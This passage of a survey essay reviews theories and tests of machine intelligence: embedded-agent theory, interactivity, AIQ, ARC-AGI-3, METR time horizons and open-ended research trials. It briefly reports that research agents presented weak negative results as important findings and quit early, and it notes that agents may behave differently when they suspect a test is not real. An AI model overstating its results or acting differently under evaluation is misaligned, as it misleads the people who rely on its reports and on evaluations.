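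The proof assumes that an adversary chooses the harmful series of actions, which must be uncomputable. Joint AIXI might never choose such a series, so Wyeth and Hutter leave open whether it would fail in practice. Their theorems are about what an agent can learn and provide no measure of intelligence.

Wyeth and Hutter think more highly of "reflective AIXI", designed by researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. It uses a reflective oracle, an imaginary device that answers questions about the probable output of programs, including programs that consult the same oracle. This makes the agent no harder to compute than the environments it considers, so it can consider environments that contain agents like itself. But they see the agent's unlimited computing power as a serious limitation, because it leaves unclear how the theory would treat an agent that improves itself.

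### Agents that predict themselves

*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, by Meulemans and colleagues, develops this approach for worlds with several agents. Their agent has beliefs about which "universe" it is in, where a universe is a rule that generates both the agent's actions and its perceptions. The agent predicts both, then chooses its actions by their expected consequences. If it initially gives the true universe a positive probability, its predictions will converge on the truth, even if the other agents keep learning and the future doesn't resemble the past.

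*World models of environment, agent and joint agent-environment systems* (2026) describes such a combined process compactly. It treats two histories as the same state if they lead to the same probabilities for all later actions and observations.

When agents predict one another, it is hard to ensure that their beliefs give the true universe a positive probability. If Anna and Ben are two such agents, Anna has to consider Ben's policy possible, but his policy depends on what he expects her to do. If she adds his policy to those she considers, her own policy may change. Ben then has to revise his beliefs, which may change his policy again. Meulemans and colleagues proved that a set of beliefs can include all computable universes and still avoid this endless revision. They did so with reflective oracles and with their own reflective universal inductor, which can predict agents that use it to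 make their predictions.

An agent's predictions about itself can change what it should do. In the twin prisoner's dilemma, two copies of an agent each choose to cooperate or defect. Suppose each gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets nothing. An agent that takes its twin's choice as given should defect, because it gets more by defecting whatever the twin does.

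An embedded agent treats its choice as evidence of what its twin will choose. If it thinks the twin will make the same choice with probability p, cooperating is worth 3p and defecting is worth p + 5(1 − p). Cooperating is better if p is greater than 5/7, or about 71 per cent.

A preference for short programs makes agents expect this kind of similarity. If one agent takes 1,000 bits to describe, two copies take only slightly more, while two unrelated agents of that length take about 2,000. Meulemans and colleagues defend the reasoning against causal decision theory, which considers only what a choice causes. They argue that an embedded agent's decision is part of how the universe develops, so treating it as an outside intervention discards useful evidence.

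The same reasoning can also keep an agent in a bad habit. It might take any departure from its usual behaviour as a sign that it is in a universe with little reward, and so never try anything else. Meulemans and colleagues proved that for any deterministic policy and environment, some initial beliefs make that policy the agent's best response. Leike and Hutter's problem of bad priors therefore remains when the agent is embedded, and Meulemans and colleagues think it may become worse.

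Meulemans and colleagues also proved that their agents eventually behave almost as well as possible, judged by the agents' own beliefs. The theory describes how agents behave but doesn't rank them by intelligence. The agents are uncomputable, and they must all share the same oracle to predict one another consistently. How an embedded agent could safely change its own goals or decision procedure remains an open problem. The theory also describes a universe only through the agent's actions and perceptions, so it doesn't directly represent damage to the agent's hardware.

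### A world that is always larger

An agent with unlimited computing power never has to decide what to leave out of its model, but according to the big world hypothesis, real agents always do, because the world is larger than they are. An agent may be unable to store the best policy for its whole life, so it should keep adapting to the part of the world it is dealing with. Researchers usually impose this constraint in experiments by limiting the agent's memory or computation. In *The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis*, Lewandowski and colleagues instead derive it from the fact that the agent is part of its environment.

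In one formal model, the environment can run any program, and each of its parts follows the same local rule, as in the Game of Life. The agent occupies a finite region and exchanges inputs and outputs with its surroundings. However large the region is, it has only finitely many states, so there are always some patterns of behaviour the agent can't produce.

Lewandowski and colleagues also propose a measure called interactivity:

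interactivity = K(future behaviour) − K(future behaviour | past behaviour)

Behaviour here includes both inputs and outputs. K is Kolmogorov complexity, and the second term is the length of the shortest program that produces the future behaviour given the past behaviour. If an agent's future behaviour takes 1,000 bits to describe without its past and 300 with it, its interactivity is 700. Purely random behaviour might take 1,000 bits either way and score 0. An agent that repeats one move might take 20 bits without its past and 5 with it, for a score of 15. A high score therefore requires future behaviour that is complex but much easier to describe using the agent's past.

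Lewandowski and colleagues proved that an agent's capacity limits how much interactivity it can reach, and that more capacity allows more interactivity. Because K is uncomputable, they approximate interactivity by comparing two predictors of the agent's behaviour, one fixed and one that keeps learning. The score is how much larger the fixed predictor's errors are.

They also proved that an agent trying to maximize this score does worse if it stops learning. This follows almost directly from the definition, because if neither predictor changes, both make the same errors and the score is zero. The theorem supports the big world hypothesis for agents that seek interactivity, but it doesn't prove that an agent with some other goal must keep learning.

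Lewandowski and colleagues trained agents that observed only their own actions. An agent with a deep linear network as its policy maintained its interactivity by producing actions that formed a slowly changing wave. Making the network deeper increased its interactivity considerably. An agent with a common type of nonlinear network couldn't maintain its interactivity, and its actions had no predictable structure.

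Interactivity measures adaptability. It is closer to Wang's idea of intelligence than to Legg and Hutter's because an agent can score well without achieving anything else. For example, the agent that produced the wave influenced only what it would observe next. Lewandowski and colleagues speculate that an agent that can maintain a certain level of interactivity could also learn any behaviour that requires no more than that level, including behaviour that earns the most reward. They have not proved this, but if they are right, interactivity would indicate how well an agent could learn to achieve goals.

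## What can be measured, and what tests of real systems show

Universal intelligence and interactivity both depend on Kolmogorov complexity, which cannot be computed exactly, so testers can only estimate them. In 2010 and 2011, researchers published two ways to estimate universal intelligence and tried them on people and simple learning programs. Most tests of today's AI agents did not come from this work.

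### Drawing environments at random

Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, estimated the score without working out the complexity of any environment. They generated random bits until these formed a complete program, then ran the program as an environment. A program of ℓ bits comes up with a probability of 2^(−ℓ), so short programs appear more often and need no extra weight. The estimate is then an ordinary average:

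Υ̂(π) = (1/N) Σᵢ V̂(π, pᵢ)

Here N is the number of programs drawn, pᵢ is one of them, and V̂(π, pᵢ) is the reward that agent π earned in one trial with pᵢ. Legg and Veness call the result the Algorithmic Intelligence Quotient, or AIQ.

In AIQ, every program that computes an environment adds to that environment's weight, not just the shortest program. This saves a lot of computation, since finding the complexity of a single 15-symbol program for the C-Test meant running more than two trillion programs. But the tester learns only the length of one program that produces an environment, not how complex the environment is.

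The reference machine runs BF, a programming language with eight symbols. Legg and Veness added an instruction that writes a random symbol, to allow noisy environments, and let each program read the agent's earlier actions. Because of the halting problem, they discarded any program that took more than 1,000 steps in one round. Rewards range from −100 to 100, and every trial has a fixed number of rounds.

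They ran each program twice, the second time with the sign of every reward reversed. Suppose a left lever gives 60 and a right lever gives −20. An agent that chooses at random averages 20 per round in the first version and −20 in the second, so its score, the average of the two, is 0. An agent that always pulls left gets 60 and then −60, so it also scores 0. An agent that learns which lever is better gets nearly 60 in the first version and nearly 20 in the second, so it scores about 40. Any agent that ignores its rewards has an expected score of 0. Deep Blue would score 0 even at chess, because half of its games would reward it for losing.

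Legg and Veness compared six agents. In trials of 100,000 rounds, they ranked as follows, from lowest to highest:

| Agent | How it chooses actions |
|---|---|
| Random | At random |
| Freq | Usually takes the action with the best average reward so far, ignoring observations |
| Q(0) | Keeps a table of the future reward to expect from each action after each observation |
| Q(λ) | Does the same, but also passes credit for a reward back to earlier actions |
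| HLQ(λ) | Works like Q(λ), but adjusts its own learning rate |
| MC-AIXI | Learns a model of the environment and samples possible futures, as an approximation of AIXI |

The researchers had expected this order. In shorter trials, MC-AIXI lost its lead because its model learns slowly, but the other agents kept their order. Giving MC-AIXI more time to search always raised its score. Letting its model take in more of the past seemed to stop helping after a point, though the margins of error were too wide to be sure.

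The result shows that an estimate of universal intelligence can rank simple agents sensibly. It provides less evidence about the choice of reference machine, which Legg and Veness consider the most worrying potential problem with the measure. They got similar results when they varied the number of symbols on the tape and when they swapped the order of observation and reward, but these were all variations on one language. They thought a machine that resembled the real world would make a better test but be much harder to build.

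The sampled environments were also small. Nearly 40 per cent of the programs had ten symbols or fewer. Legg and Veness found programs with fewer than five symbols uninteresting and many with thirty incomprehensible. The agent's actions can affect what happens next, and each new program presents something unfamiliar. But the agent starts every trial afresh, so a disastrous mistake can affect only the rest of that trial.

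### One test for people and machines

In *Measuring universal intelligence* (2010), Hernández-Orallo and Dowe wanted a test that could compare any person, animal or machine, fast or slow. They called it an "anytime" test because the examiner can stop it at any moment and still get a score, which becomes more reliable the longer the test runs. The difficulty adapts to the subject, so the examiner doesn't waste time on environments that are far too easy or too hard. The rewards are balanced so that random behaviour earns zero on average, an idea that Legg and Veness borrowed.

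Insa-Cabrera, Dowe and colleagues (2011), in *Comparing humans and AI agents*, built a simplified version with an interface that people could use. They compared people with Q-learning, the method behind three of Legg and Veness's agents. According to Legg and Veness, each environment had three, six or nine randomly connected states. The states that gave rewards and punishments changed over time, following a fixed random path that the player could try to learn.

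The people did no better than Q-learning, a short program that fills in a table. Insa-Cabrera and colleagues took this as a reason to question the test, rather than as evidence that the program is about as intelligent as a person. Their questions included which environments the test should contain, how long it should last and how far it should measure the acquisition of knowledge. Three of them had argued in *Evaluating a reinforcement learning algorithm with a general intelligence test*, a companion paper about Q-learning alone, that general tests of this kind were at least feasible.

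Legg and Veness suspected that the environments suited algorithms because their patterns were simple and random. People are good at recognising objects and guessing what others will do, and neither skill helps in an abstract world with nine states. The tie could therefore mean that the test was a poor sample of Legg and Hutter's environments, most of which are far larger. It could also mean that averaging over such environments doesn't capture what people usually mean by intelligence, and the experiment doesn't show which explanation is right.

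Hernández-Orallo, Dowe and their colleagues responded by looking for better environments. A short random program almost never contains another agent, whereas animals and people evolved among competitors and companions. In 2011 they proposed a "Darwin-Wallace distribution", which favours environments inhabited by agents that have done well in earlier ones (listed on the anYnt project's *Anytime Universal Intelligence* page). Nobody could compute this distribution, so they suggested a substitute in which agents that pass one level of the test become the inhabitants of the next.

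A language model could take either test, since a program can turn the symbols into text, but neither has become a standard way to measure language models.

### ARC-AGI-3

Chollet's definition of intelligence as efficient learning has had more influence on current tests. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* describes the first two versions of his visual puzzles as measuring "passive fluid intelligence". In both versions, the test-taker sees a few worked examples and gives an answer.

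The third version, which the foundation presented in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), consists of small turn-based games that come without instructions or a stated goal. Players have to try actions, notice what changes, work out the rules and the goal, and then plan a way to win. One game is a maze with guards and moving patrols. The games contain no language and require only basic notions, such as what an object is, so general knowledge should be little help.

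A static puzzle tests only whether the final answer is right. In a game, a tester can also count the player's actions, which shows how much experience the player needed to find a working strategy. ARC Prize considers this conversion of information into behaviour central to intelligence. ARC-AGI-3 counts exploratory actions too, whereas the test by Schaul and colleagues let agents explore without lowering their scores.

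To set a human baseline, ARC Prize tested about 500 members of the public without selecting them for skill at puzzles. People could solve every game. The baseline for each level is the median number of actions taken by the players who completed it. This is somewhat demanding because it leaves out anyone who got stuck.

When ARC-AGI-3 came out in March 2026, every leading AI model scored below 1 per cent, according to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*. Within months, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored close to the maximum. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports its results under two setups. In the standard setup, the model can carry forward only the notes it chooses to write. In the other, it also keeps its hidden reasoning between moves and condenses long histories.

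| Reasoning effort | Score with notes only | Score with reasoning kept |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

When its reasoning was kept and it ran at maximum effort, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96 per cent of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize had expected people to remain more efficient even after machines could solve the games. Its staff found that once a leading model had understood how a game worked, it usually finished the game about as efficiently as a person. Astra also invented a compact notation to record the positions of objects and plan its moves.

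The table shows that memory mattered much more than extra reasoning. A score therefore describes a model together with its surrounding software, just as optimization power describes a whole system and not an algorithm. The setup that keeps the model's reasoning seems fairer for comparisons with people, since people don't forget their thoughts between moves. The notes-only setup is better for comparing models from different companies, because they all work under the same conditions.

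ARC-AGI-3 measures only part of Chollet's formula. It counts the experience a system needs during a game, but not its prior knowledge. The games are new, so a model can't rely on memorized solutions, but it may have learned a lot about games in general. The score also leaves out computing costs. Astra's best run cost about $19,000 for the whole set of games, while ARC Prize paid people roughly $13 for each game they attempted, before bonuses.

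Astra's results are good evidence that a machine can learn unfamiliar rules by acting. They are weaker evidence about open environments because, as ARC Prize points out, its games are deterministic, with fixed rules and goals. A bad move makes a player less efficient but cannot do lasting damage.

### How long a task an agent can finish

*Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes how METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, measures agents by the difficulty of the tasks they can complete. METR measures a task's difficulty by how long skilled people take to complete it. Agents then attempt the same tasks, and METR fits a curve that relates an agent's chance of success to the human time. The agent's 50 per cent time horizon is the task length, in human time, at which the curve predicts that it will succeed half the time.

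Suppose an agent completes nine out of ten tasks that take an expert 15 minutes, half of those that take two hours, and one in ten of those that take 16 hours. Its time horizon, the task length at which it succeeds half the time, is two hours. The length at which it would succeed 80 per cent of the time is about 32 minutes. Both figures measure how long the tasks take an expert. Agents usually work several times faster than people on tasks they can do.

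An agent's results also vary among tasks of similar length. GPT-5 had a time horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes. Of the tasks roughly that long, it always succeeded at a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, reported METR's results from November. Time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months, or growing tenfold a year. The best public models had reached about an hour in March 2025, and by November 2026 they reached up to 27 hours on a new, harder set of tasks with checkable answers. On METR's coding and optimization tasks, models usually matched or beat the skilled people who had tried them.

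Most of the tasks come from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The tasks in METR's earlier set were self-contained, had clear instructions and could be scored automatically. METR calls such tasks "cleaner" than most paid work, which involves other people and goals that are hard to score. The human times come from people new to each project, so a two-hour task is one that would take a new contractor two hours. Someone who knew the project might need much less. METR found that agents did worse on messier tasks, and that their results dropped substantially when people judged the whole work instead of relying on automatic checks.

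The time a task takes people is also an imperfect measure of how hard it is for a machine. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed the results of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks. Tasks that take people about 30 minutes were only slightly harder for the AI systems than tasks that take about two. Raising a system's time horizon from three minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. Fithian recommends publishing time horizons with charts that show how well human time predicts difficulty for machines.

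None of the formal definitions corresponds to METR's time horizon. Goertzel's pragmatic general intelligence comes closest because it also concentrates on tasks that matter in a particular setting, but it averages an agent's success and doesn't use human time as its unit. Legg and Hutter wanted a measure that assumed nothing specific to humans. METR's unit doesn't meet that aim, but it produces a number that an employer can understand.

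### Agents doing open-ended work

Some researchers now give agents projects that aren't scored automatically. In *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (2026), an agent had to develop a simple iPhone app and publish it in Apple's App Store. It succeeded, but a person had to intervene once because the agent had forgotten where it had stored some login details. The researchers thought the agent could have avoided needing this help. Although this was real work in the outside world, success was still easy to recognise by checking whether the app was in the store.

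Research is harder to judge. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) took the main questions from two papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. An agent built on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 had six days to answer each question, with $3,000 to spend on the language model, further credit for experiments and full access to the web. It couldn't look up the answers because the papers had not yet been published. The original authors then reviewed the agent's papers as they would any submission.

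| Criterion | Paper on AI personas | Paper on TabPFN, a model for tables of data |
|---|---|---|
| Quality | 2 out of 4 | 1 out of 4 |
| Clarity | 1 out of 4 | 2 out of 4 |
| Significance | 2 out of 4 | 2 out of 4 |
| Originality | 3 out of 4 | 2 out of 4 |
| Overall | 2 out of 6 | 1 out of 6 |

Both reviewers clearly rejected the papers. The agents had done all the engineering without help, and their initial ideas closely resembled those of the original authors. But they tested these ideas on small or artificial datasets and presented weak negative results as important findings. Each agent gave up its most ambitious aims within ten hours and never fundamentally changed its approach afterwards. When automated reviewers criticised the papers, the agents added caveats and carried on. They stopped early, with more than half of their language model budget unspent, although their papers hadn't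 met the standard they were aiming for.

Wang's definition describes these failures better than Legg and Hutter's because it stresses managing resources and adapting. The agents had plenty of feedback and money but used both poorly. However, people chose the research questions, so the trial left out one kind of openness that Weinbaum and Veitas consider essential.

Two papers are a small sample. The reviewers knew that an AI had written them, and may have preferred their own way of answering the question. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the projects with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and its own software, and saw nearly all the same failures, so the first agent's software is unlikely to have caused them.

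Newer models have come out since that trial. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from the daily work of Epoch AI, a research institute. None met the standard Epoch expects of an employee, not even the two that lead its general index of AI capabilities. Evidently, a high score on standard benchmarks doesn't guarantee acceptable work in an ordinary office.

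### Is the gap growing?

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, who all co-wrote the study, see a "growing chasm" between verifiable and open-ended tasks, and the two rejected papers are part of the evidence for it. The three researchers point out that most attempts to measure whether AI can automate AI research use verifiable tasks, whose results people can check quickly and reliably, and that progress on these has been rapid.

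One reason to expect a gap is the way companies train their models. In reinforcement learning, a model tries many solutions and learns from those that succeed. This works well for code and mathematics, where a computer can check the solutions. It is harder to apply to choosing a research direction, because it may take years to learn whether the choice was good.

Some tasks in METR's November tests depended on judgment. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. But Kinniment and colleagues found that models were also improving on tasks that are hard to score.

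Todd (2026), in *"Unverifiable" tasks won't stop AI progress*, thinks people often confuse AI being worse at a task with AI improving slowly at it. In Todd's view, AI is only a couple of years behind on tasks that are harder to verify. Training also works for these tasks but takes longer, and some of what a model learns from verifiable tasks carries over to them. Todd accepts that a few abilities, such as research taste and creative writing, may be improving more slowly than average.

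These positions are closer than they seem, because whether the gap between verifiable and open-ended tasks is growing depends on whether it is measured in task length or in years. Suppose models can do verifiable tasks that take a person 64 minutes and open-ended tasks that take one minute, and that both lengths double every four months. After a year, the lengths are 512 minutes and eight minutes. The difference has grown from about one hour to more than eight, but open-ended work is still two years behind.

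The evidence doesn't yet show which description is right. Two rejected papers show that a gap existed in the summer of 2026, but measuring its growth requires comparable trials at different times. Kapoor and colleagues plan to repeat their trials regularly with new models. Landgrebe and Smith's case for a permanent limit on what machines can do would be weak if the gap in years stayed the same, and stronger if machines hardly improved at open-ended work while time horizons kept doubling.

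### Mistakes that can't be undone

Testers usually prevent an agent's failures from having lasting effects, which keeps the tests safe but leaves out a property of open environments. METR runs an agent six times on each task, and a failed run doesn't affect the next. In 2026, however, testers discovered that some environments they had thought were closed were connected to the real world.

A 50 per cent time horizon is a poor guide to work in which one failure can be fatal. Even an agent that succeeded 99 per cent of the time would have only about a 37 per cent chance of completing 100 such tasks without a failure. METR doesn't report horizons at that level of reliability, because measuring them would take many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few faulty tasks could distort the result.

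Testers could study caution in a simulation by giving each copy of an agent a single life and counting everything it does from the start, so that it could lose points for exploring recklessly. They would need many copies to get a reliable average. The result would still depend on how well the simulated dangers matched real ones, and on whether the agent behaved the same way when it suspected that the danger wasn't real.
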